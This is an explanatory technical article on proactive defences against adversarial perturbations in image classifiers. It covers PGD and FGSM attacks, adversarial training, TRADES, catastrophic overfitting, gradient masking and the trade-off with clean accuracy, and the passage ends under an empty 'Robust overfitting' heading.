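# Proactive defences that make image classifiers resist adversarial perturbations

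## Adversarial perturbations and what a proactive defence is

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "truck" or "frog". An adversarial example is an image that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too small for a person to see. Attacks on learned filters are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces them to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear e-mail filters by editing the messages. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" about ten years later, when the surprise was how small a change could fool a deep network.

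A proactive defence prepares the classifier in advance so that it still labels a perturbed image correctly. Some defences achieve this, but others only make harmful perturbations harder to find, and telling the two apart requires some technical tools.

### The classifier, its loss and the gradient

CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, holds 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes. Each measures 32 × 32 pixels, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, so the classifier's input x is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). The network uses x and its parameters θ, the weights set during training, to compute a score for every class. The label is the class with the highest score. Each possible image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and an adversarial perturbation moves an image across the decision boundary, the surface where the label changes.

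The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number measuring how badly the network's scores for image x fit its true label y. It is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Training uses gradients to adjust θ and lower the loss with the images fixed, while an attacker uses them to adjust the image and raise the loss with θ fixed. The attacker's gradient, ∇ₓL, contains the rate at which the loss changes as each of the image's 3,072 pixel values increases. Backpropagation, which is used to train the network, also computes this gradient efficiently.

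### Perturbation budgets

To specify how slight a change must be, papers usually measure the perturbation δ, the difference between the altered image and the original, with a norm and cap it at a perturbation budget ε. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). Image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels. Many papers write the same budget as "ε = 8".

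The two norms permit different changes. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 forbids. But spread evenly over all 3,072 values, the ℓ2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3/255 to each, while the ℓ∞ budget allows 8/255 to each, for an ℓ2 length of about 1.74. Robustness under one norm is therefore little evidence of robustness under the other, which has to be tested separately.

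### Why tiny changes are enough

The simplest case is a linear score, s = Σwᵢxᵢ + b, with one weight wᵢ per pixel value. A perturbation δ changes this score by Σwᵢδᵢ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the score increases most, by ε·Σ|wᵢ|, when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign.

Suppose that an image has 3,072 pixel values, every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255. The worst perturbation shifts the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If each sign is chosen at random instead, most contributions cancel, and the typical shift is √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. Both perturbations change each pixel value by the same amount, but the worst one shifts the score about 55 times as far. The gap widens with resolution, because the worst-case shift grows with the number of pixel values and the random shift only with its square root. At 64 × 64 pixels,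 the shifts are about 3.9 and 0.035. Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how far the winning score was ahead, but this gap explains how a classifier can classify images correctly despite camera noise and still fail on a perturbation no larger.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A linear classifier's error rate in telling 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% under the worst-case perturbation at ε = 0.25, which leaves the digits readable to people. They also trained a neural network on images with random noise of ±ε per pixel, but this helped little. The network still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without the noise.

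Their further claim, that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly, has weaker support. It assumes that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in the same linear region of the network. In the experiments of *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), the two lay in different regions, and the path towards the adversarial example was markedly less linear than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic still holds for linear scores, and a score can still rise along a nonlinear path, but these results show that the arithmetic does not fully explain why deep networks are vulnerable. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification*, Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt (2020) review several rival explanations, including boundaries that tilt too close to the data and image features that predict the label well but break easily, and find none that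 the field generally accepts. Defenders have no agreed cause to remove, so they have to rely on testing.

### The one-step attack and PGD

For a deep network the gradient takes over the role of the weights. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper, is a single step:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss at the original image, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. This is the worst perturbation within the budget when the score is linear, but for a deep network it assumes that the gradient stays about the same over the full step, which may not be true.

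Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the one long step with many short ones:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent starts from a random point within the budget. At each round, the attacker computes the gradient at the current image xₜ, takes a step of size α, and applies the projection Π, which returns the result to the allowed set. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection moves any pixel value more than ε from its original back to the limit. Under ℓ2, the step usually follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the name is a little unfortunate, because it already belongs to a much more general optimisation method and the attack differs from the earlier basic iterative method only in its random start.

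Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) largely established PGD as the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does. They could not rule out isolated perturbations with higher loss that gradient-based attacks fail to find.

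### Two kinds of accuracy, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a named attack and budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist perturbations and then attacked it at ε = 8/255. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust accuracy fell as the attack searched more thoroughly, from 56.1% under FGSM to 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Any measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true one, since a better attack may find perturbations that the tester's attack missed.

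The result also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the architecture, the parameters and the details of any defence, and can compute ∇ₓL directly. A black-box attacker has none of these, but some can send the classifier images and read its outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Black-box attacks are practical because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an example made on one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training data. The attacker trains a substitute model, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and submits the results to the target. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) describes a case in which attackers trained substitutes on the outputs of classifiers that large companies hosted online, and caused misclassification rates above 80%.

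Transfer is not reliable, though. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that transfer anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the dataset. The choice of substitute alone can make a defence look excellent, as three further measurements on the network of Mądry and colleagues show, all with 7-step PGD at the same budget:

| Model on which the attacker computed the perturbation | Robust accuracy |
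|---|---|
| The network itself (white-box) | 50.0% |
| A separately trained copy with the same defence | 64.2% |
| A copy trained only on clean images | 86.0% |

The last figure is barely below the clean accuracy of 87.3%. It comes from an attacker with a poor substitute.

The threat model consists of the norm and budget that limit the attacker, together with the attacker's knowledge and queries. Machado and colleagues concede that full white-box access is probably the rarest case in deployed systems, but it remains the usual test because it is the harshest. Serban and colleagues (2020) add that most published defences give a false sense of security by assuming the attacker does not know the defence exists.

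### Proactive and reactive defences

Machado and colleagues sort defences by objective. A proactive defence is meant to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly. A reactive defence is meant to detect adversarial images before they reach the classifier, and it usually discards them or sends them for repair. It can therefore leave an image unlabelled, which is acceptable for a photo upload but much less so for a car approaching a road sign.

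Several families of method pursue the proactive aim:

- Adversarial training generates perturbed images against the current network and trains on them with their correct labels.
- Sensitivity reduction uses penalties or architectural limits to stop the scores from changing quickly as the image changes.
- Input transformation compresses, resizes or coarsens the image before classification, in the hope of destroying the perturbation.
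- Purification has a generative model, a network that has learned to produce images like those in the training data, rebuild the image first.
- Ensembles combine several classifiers, on the assumption that one perturbation will not fool them all.

Defences in any of these families can cause gradient masking, by design or by accident. Gradient masking leaves an attacker without useful gradients while the decision boundary stays roughly where it was.

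Surveys disagree about nearly all of this vocabulary. The table shows how three of them classify the same four defences. Defensive distillation, in the second row, trains a second network on the softened class probabilities produced by the first.

| Defence | Machado and colleagues | Serban and colleagues (2018) | Serban and colleagues (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | Proactive, gradient masking | Proactive, robust training | By design, adversarial training |
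| Defensive distillation | Proactive, gradient masking | Proactive, architecture | By design, architecture |
| Reducing the image's colour depth | Proactive, preprocessing | Reactive, input transformation | Guard, input transformation |
| A detector on the network's inner layers | Reactive, auxiliary model | Reactive, detection | Guard, detection |

Part of the disagreement is about what "reactive" means. Machado and colleagues classify a defence by what it does with a suspicious image. The 2018 survey by Serban and colleagues classifies it by where it sits in the pipeline, so anything that acts before the image reaches the model is reactive, even if every image ends up with a label. Another survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), divides defences by whether they come before or after the network is built, which also makes cleaning up the input reactive. By 2020 Serban and colleagues had adopted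 the older security meaning, in which a reactive defender responds to known attacks and a proactive one anticipates new ones. They argued that small norm-bounded perturbations are a known threat, so most of the literature is reactive, including adversarial training. They stopped using the two terms to classify defences and instead sorted them into "guards" around the model and "defences by design" within it. Their point is fair as a comment on the field, but under this meaning "reactive" no longer distinguishes one method from another.

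The other part concerns gradient masking. The 2018 survey has a separate class for defences by obfuscation, alongside the proactive ones, but lists no members because the techniques overlap so heavily with training methods and architectures. Machado and colleagues instead classify all adversarial training as gradient masking. This has some basis, since Kurakin and colleagues report that many forms of adversarial training mask gradients in practice, but the label is misleading for the whole family. If the gradients of the network that Mądry and colleagues trained had been useless, perturbations from a substitute network should have done more damage than the white-box attack, but they did less.

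Here, "proactive" has the meaning Machado and colleagues gave it, so input transformation and purification count as proactive as long as the image gets a label. "Gradient masking" refers to an effect that a test can reveal in any family of defence.

### The order of work

A defender should first specify the threat model, because a claim of robustness cannot be falsified without one. The threat model should also describe a plausible attacker. Serban and colleagues argued in 2018 that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down, and that small perturbations matter for security mainly where a person might notice large ones. The defender can then choose a defence whose mechanism addresses the threat model and test it with adaptive attacks, which are designed specifically to break that defence using knowledge of how it works.

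Finally, these defences lower accuracy on clean (unperturbed) images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares robust classifiers with ordinary ones. Its robust CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 reached 82% to 94% clean accuracy, and 27% to 64% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Where a direct match was possible, their clean accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same architecture. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, robust accuracy ranged from 16% to 54%. The loss in clean accuracy affects users even when there is no attack, and Machado and colleagues doubt that a large loss is reasonable where attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm.

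## Training on adversarial examples and what it costs

Adversarial training attacks the network during training and trains it on the resulting perturbed images. This can move the decision boundary away from the original images, but it can also appear to work when it has failed.

### The objective

Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

min_θ E[ max_{δ∈S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of allowed perturbations. Under an ℓ∞ budget, it contains every δ whose entries are all at most ε in absolute value. E is the average over images x and their labels y. The inner maximum is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause on one image, which is what an attacker tries to achieve. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it minimizes the average of these highest losses instead of the average loss on clean images.

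If the loss were small for every δ in S, no attack within the budget could succeed. But computing the inner maximum exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice PGD estimates it, and any guarantee depends on how close that estimate is to the true maximum.

The weight update treats the perturbation found by PGD as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at the worst perturbation is also the gradient of the inner maximum. Neural networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on observing that the loss on perturbed images fell steadily during training.

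### One training iteration

The usual settings on CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used them for some of the most robust classifiers of the time, and Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, still use them. One iteration on a batch of, say, 128 images goes as follows:

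1. Start PGD from a random perturbation of each image, with every entry between −8/255 and 8/255.
2. Take ten PGD steps with the weights held fixed. Each step moves every pixel value by 2/255, and the projection then keeps the value within 8/255 of its original and between 0 and 1.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images with their true labels, and update the weights once.

The program then discards the perturbations. When the same images come up in the next epoch (one pass through the training set), the weights have changed and the attack starts over. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in running PGD from several starting points within one iteration.

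To see how the projection works, suppose the red value of one pixel is 100 out of 255, so the budget allows it to range from 92 to 108. The random start puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive for three steps, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, and the projection brings it back to 108. It stays there as long as the gradient remains positive. If changes elsewhere in the image turn the gradient negative, the value moves back to 106. Ten steps of two levels cover 20 levels, more than the 16 between the limits, so the value can reach either limit from any start. An original value of 250 has a narrower range, from 242 to 255, because no pixel value can exceed 255.

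### Why the boundary moves

The perturbed images that an ℓ∞ budget allows form a small box around each training image. Ordinary training only requires the image itself to be on the correct side of the decision boundary, so the boundary can cut through the box. PGD searches the box for the point where the network's loss is highest, which is often across the boundary. Training the network to lower the loss at that point pushes the boundary outwards. In the next epoch, PGD searches the same box for another weak point in the updated network.

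A decision boundary that avoids the box of allowed perturbations around each point has to be more complicated than one that only separates the points, so it takes a larger network. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, although they could learn the digits from clean images. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the layers ten times wider. The wide network reached 95.2% accuracy on clean images with ordinary training, compared with 87.3% after adversarial training.

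The best evidence that adversarial training moves the decision boundary comes from small networks whose robustness can be proved. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) trained two such networks on MNIST and checked them with mixed-integer linear programming, an exact search that can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes a label. At ε = 0.1, 97.7% of test images survived a PGD attack on the PGD-trained network, and the exact method proved 96.7% safe, so PGD missed adversarial examples for at most 1% of the test images. The exact method was too slow for the same networks at ε = 0.3 and for any network trained on a larger dataset, so claims about the robustness of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers rest on testing them with attacks.

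### TRADES and the choice of β

Min-max training uses only perturbed images, and offers no direct way to choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which does. They begin by splitting the robust error, the share of images that some allowed perturbation can cause the network to mislabel:

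robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of images that the network mislabels without a perturbation. The boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. The robust error is the sum of the two, so a natural error of 15% and a boundary error of 30% give a robust error of 45%.

TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the loss:

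L(f(x), y) + β · max_{δ∈S} KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network computes for x, and the KL divergence measures how much two such lists differ. The term L rewards correct labels on clean images. The KL term penalises any change in the prediction within the box, whether or not the prediction is right, and so pushes the boundary away from the image. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms.

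During training, PGD now raises the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed images, instead of the loss against the true label. At the clean image, this divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is also zero, so the attack starts from a tiny random displacement. The weight update uses both the clean and the perturbed image.

With β = 6 and a perturbation budget of 0.031, just under 8/255, a wide network trained with TRADES reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD. The network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% and 47.0% in the same test. Running PGD for 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy only to 56.4%, and transfer attacks showed no sign of gradient masking either. A TRADES network trained with β = 1 had 49.1% robust accuracy under white-box PGD, but 70.1% when the perturbations came from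 a network trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, and 87.6% when they came from an undefended network.

Raising β brings diminishing returns. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, going from β = 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points and cost 4.3 points of clean accuracy. Going from 1 to 5 added only 6.0 points and cost another 5.3. Beyond some value, robust accuracy can fall as well. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, varied β for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255:

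| β | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71.22% | 95.21% |
| 3 | 71.31% | 94.35% |
| 4 | 71.06% | 94.07% |
| 5 | 70.98% | 93.39% |
| 6 | 70.69% | 93.07% |

Robust accuracy peaks at β = 3, and higher values reduce both robust and clean accuracy for this network. Even raising β from 2 to 3 is doubtful, because it adds 0.09 points of robust accuracy (nine of the 10,000 test images) and lowers clean accuracy by 0.86 points. Earlier work cited by Wu and colleagues found β = 5 best on CIFAR-10 for WideResNets, the wide convolutional networks that most robust classifiers use, and Wu and colleagues used 5 for their transformers on CIFAR-100. No single value suits every case, so a sensible procedure is to try several between about 2 and 6, measure both accuracies on held-out images, and take the lowest β beyond which robust accuracy hardly improves. Robust accuracy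 has to be measured with a stronger test than PGD alone, because low values of β carry their own risk.

### When one attack step is too few

Most of the computation in adversarial training goes to the ten attack steps, so an obvious way to reduce it is to train with FGSM, which needs only one. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) trained a ResNet-18 this way on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The model gained robustness for about 22 epochs, but around epoch 23 its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%. Its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7% at the same time, so a developer who monitored only the attack used in training would mistake the collapse for a large improvement. Wong and colleagues had named this collapse catastrophic overfitting.

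FGSM relies on the gradient staying much the same throughout the box, so Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. It equals 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. During the collapse, it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Training can lower the loss on FGSM images either by moving the boundary or by bending the loss surface until the FGSM step lands on an image the model still classifies correctly. After the collapse, the boundary still ran through the boxes and PGD found it easily, so training had unintentionally produced gradient masking.

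The same researchers reproduced the collapse in a network with one convolutional layer and only four filters. One filter had turned into a kind of edge detector that amplified pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they could not trace the collapse to individual filters.

Wong and colleagues' simple remedy was to start FGSM from a random point in the box. With a step of 10/255, this gave 46.1% accuracy under PGD, compared with 0.0% without a random start. They suggested that it worked because the network was trained on perturbations from the whole box, not just its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but forcing every perturbation into a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, against 50.5% for normal PGD training, so the variety of perturbations did not explain the improvement. Their own explanation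 is that a random start makes the final perturbation shorter on average, and the gradient is a better guide over a short distance. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 and no randomness reached 45.4%, about the same as the 45.6% with a random start.

A random start also only postpones the problem. In the experiments of Andriushchenko and Flammarion it extended the workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero again. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that it delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Several other remedies exist:

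- **Early stopping.** Wong and colleagues measured PGD accuracy on a small batch of training images and stopped when it plunged. This saved 38.9% robust accuracy in a run that would have ended at zero, but clean accuracy was only 71.1%, compared with 85.2% for the collapsed network.
- **Gradient alignment.** Andriushchenko and Flammarion added a penalty, GradAlign, that grows as the alignment falls. It prevented the collapse at budgets up to 32/255 and in runs of up to 200 epochs, but made FGSM training about three times slower.
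- **Noise on the image.** *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplifies GradAlign until only the random noise is left, added to the image itself, and attributes the benefit to a straighter loss surface.
- **A few batches of PGD.** In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), switching to PGD training for a few batches at each collapse let the network recover repeatedly.

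Later methods reuse perturbations from earlier epochs as starting points, or omit the projection. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and concludes that they still do not adequately explain the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw two-step PGD training fail as well at larger budgets. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, ordinary FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. With any of these methods, the warning sign is that accuracy under FGSM rises while accuracy under PGD drops.

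### When TRADES overstates robustness

Although TRADES uses many attack steps, it can still mask gradients in a way that PGD does not reveal. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings (β = 3, batches of 256 images and a learning rate of 0.1) and changed only the random seed. Square Attack is the member of AutoAttack that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients. Two of the runs gave the following results.

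| | Clean accuracy | 10-step PGD | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular run | 53.6% | 24.4% | 24.3% | 20.3% |
| Unstable run | 55.9% | 28.7% | 12.2% | 10.4% |

Anyone choosing between these networks by clean accuracy and PGD would pick the unstable one, which is about half as robust. Some gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack is normal. A ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD scored 49.1% under 20 steps of PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack, a gap of about five points. In the unstable run, the gap was 18 points. The Square Attack result is even clearer evidence that the gradients are misleading, since an attack that doesn't use gradients should not otherwise do more damage than one that does.

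Li and colleagues trained ten times at each of several settings on CIFAR-100, and counted a run as unstable when its PGD accuracy exceeded its Square Attack accuracy by at least eight points. With β = 1, every run was unstable. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable with batches of 128 images, seven with batches of 256, and none with batches of 512. With β = 6, at most one run in ten was unstable at any setting. Reducing the learning rate to 0.01 also eliminated the instability at β = 3, but not at β = 1. The risk was lower on CIFAR-10, which has fewer classes. Lowering β to recover clean accuracy therefore makes this failure more likely. It is less likely to affect the results of the sweep by Wu and colleagues, because they used batches of 1,024 and measured robustness with AutoAttack.

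The likely cause is that the TRADES attack compares the network's outputs with each other rather than with the true label. Li and colleagues think the network can overfit to this attack, so that gradient steps hardly change the outputs but other perturbations still do. In the unstable run they examined most closely, the gradients of the KL term spiked in the epoch when the instability began, while those of the clean term stayed fairly steady. This result, from a single seed, fits their explanation but does not prove it.

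Two signs appear during training. Accuracy on the perturbed training images catches up with accuracy on the clean ones, and sometimes passes it, which makes no sense if the perturbations are doing harm. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) also rises sharply. This is a measure of how much further the attack could still raise the loss, judging by the gradient g at the perturbed image x′:

FOSC = max_{δ∈S} ⟨x + δ − x′, g⟩

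Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the first-order stationary condition equals ε·Σ|gᵢ| − Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)gᵢ, where x is the original image, x′ is the adversarial example and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. It is zero when every pixel value with a non-zero gradient has moved by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, and large when PGD has stopped far from any such point.

The safest remedies are to increase β, use larger batches, lower the learning rate or retrain with another seed. Li and colleagues also propose adding Gaussian noise to the inputs whenever FOSC passes a threshold, so that training can recover without a restart. Some unstable runs recover on their own. Since a run can switch between stable and unstable from one epoch to the next, it makes sense to run Square Attack on a few hundred held-out images before choosing which epoch's weights to keep.

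### What training costs

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an adversarial training iteration with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. A rough count for TRADES gives the same ratio. If a forward pass through the network takes one unit of compute, and computing gradients for the layers' inputs and for the weights takes one unit each, an ordinary iteration takes three units. An attack step needs no weight gradients, so it takes two units, and ten steps take 20. The clean prediction that the attack works against takes one more forward pass, and the weight update takes three units each for the clean and perturbed images, for a total of 27.

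The time adversarial training takes depends heavily on the rest of the training recipe. Wong and colleagues ran the original code of Mądry and colleagues, which uses seven attack steps, on their own hardware and estimated that training would take 4,966 minutes, or about 83 hours. They then used a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and falls once, which reduces the number of epochs needed. With these changes, PGD training took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and FGSM training with a random start took 6.3. Most of the saving therefore came from the changes to the recipe rather than the attack. Given more time, PGD training reached 50.7% in 69 minutes, and the best FGSM run reached 46.1% in 12. For a dataset of this size, the hour saved hardly justifies the risk of a collapse. The argument for a single attack step is stronger on ImageNet,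 where FGSM training took 12 hours, compared with 52 for "free" adversarial training, an earlier shortcut that updates the image and the weights from the same gradient computation. Both had about 43% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255.

### What it costs in clean accuracy

Papers on robust classifiers usually report their clean accuracy but not that of an ordinary network for comparison. *VanillaBench* makes this comparison for 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The gaps below are averages in percentage points. The "similar architecture" column uses the nearest available network where no result had been published for an ordinary version of the same network.

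| Dataset and budget | Robust models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to same architecture only | Gap to best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 | 7.9 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 | 14.0 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 17.9 |

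The gaps between models matched by architecture range from 3.5 to 17.5 points. They are a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the best ordinary models often use newer designs. But 94 of the 184 matches are only approximate, and the ordinary accuracies come from published papers and code collections rather than from new training runs under equal conditions. About a quarter of the robust models for the two CIFAR ℓ∞ settings also used additional data, which could make the loss look smaller.

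The gap varies widely between models. For CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ budget, the gap between a robust network and an ordinary one of identical architecture ranged from 2.2 to 15.8 points. The figure captions in *VanillaBench* give a narrower range, 4.8 to 7.8, and put the highest robust accuracy at 64%, but the paper's results include a model with 75.3%, so the tables are more reliable. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust network with an ordinary one, has the smallest gap to the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, at 4.3 points.

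### Whether the loss of accuracy is inevitable

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, argue that the trade-off can be a property of the data distribution, in which case no training method or amount of data would remove it. They prove this for an artificial problem with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals y with probability p, say 95%. It also has d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. A single weak feature is a poor predictor of the class. But if η = 3/√d, the average of all d weak features has an expected value three standard deviations from zero, so it has the correct sign more than 99% of the time.

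An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η can shift the mean of every weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so that together they point to the wrong class. With 3,072 weak features, the budget is only about 0.11, which is too small to hide whether the strong feature is +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. By the theorem, any other classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), which is 19δ when p = 0.95. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 19% when clean accuracy is 99%, and at most 76% when clean accuracy is 96%.

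The factor of 19 is the ratio of the 95% of examples whose strong feature is right to the 5% whose strong feature is wrong. To exceed 95% accuracy, a classifier has to get some of the 5% right by giving the weak features more weight than the strong one. The attacker can then make the other 95% of examples look just like that 5%.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker's altered examples are not proper adversarial examples under its definition, though it grants that other definitions may lead to other conclusions. The objection has some force. In the artificial problem, the altered example really is more typical of the other class, so even someone who knew the true probabilities would change their answer after the attack. The same is true of a simpler example by Zhang and colleagues, in which the correct label alternates along a line in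 intervals as short as the budget. *VanillaBench* cites a 2022 paper by Pang and colleagues, who argue that a proper definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy.

For photographs, redefining errors to exclude perturbed images that no longer fit their original label would probably solve only part of the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues had people label CIFAR-10 images that AutoAttack had perturbed to fool their most robust network. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of such images, while the network failed on 26%.

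Another reply is that better training can reduce the loss of clean accuracy in practice, even if theory does not rule it out. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with self-training. An ordinary classifier first labels extra images, and the robust network then learns to match those labels on both clean and perturbed versions of the images. The size of the loss also depends on the task. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues measured almost the same clean accuracy with TRADES (99.48%) as with ordinary training (99.50%). Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when training images were scarce, and reduced it only as the training set grew.

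The theorem shows that a trade-off must exist for some kinds of data, but not whether this applies to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, or how much accuracy must be lost. In *VanillaBench*, the average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model went from 87.5% to 91.0%. Better architectures explain some of that rise. To measure how much accuracy robustness sacrifices in a particular application, a developer has to train an undefended network with the same architecture and data and compare its clean accuracy with that of the robust network.

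## Making robustness carry over to new images and new perturbations

Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images, but tests this with only one attack within one perturbation budget. In use, a classifier faces new images, attackers who search the same budget more thoroughly, and attackers who alter images in ways the budget doesn't cover. Researchers call all three problems generalisation, but they have different causes and remedies.

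Robustness usually carries over to stronger attacks within the same budget, provided the gradients are reliable. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD, and RobustBench lists it at 44.0% under AutoAttack. The main TRADES network drops from 56.6% under PGD to 53.1% under AutoAttack. In both cases, PGD had missed only a few adversarial examples. Accuracy tends to drop more when a defence adds a component that interferes with gradients. For example, one WideResNet on RobustBench has an extra block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 71.3%, but adding perturbations transferred from the network it was built on reduced this to 64.2%.

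New images and new kinds of perturbation cause trouble even when the gradients are sound.

### Robust overfitting

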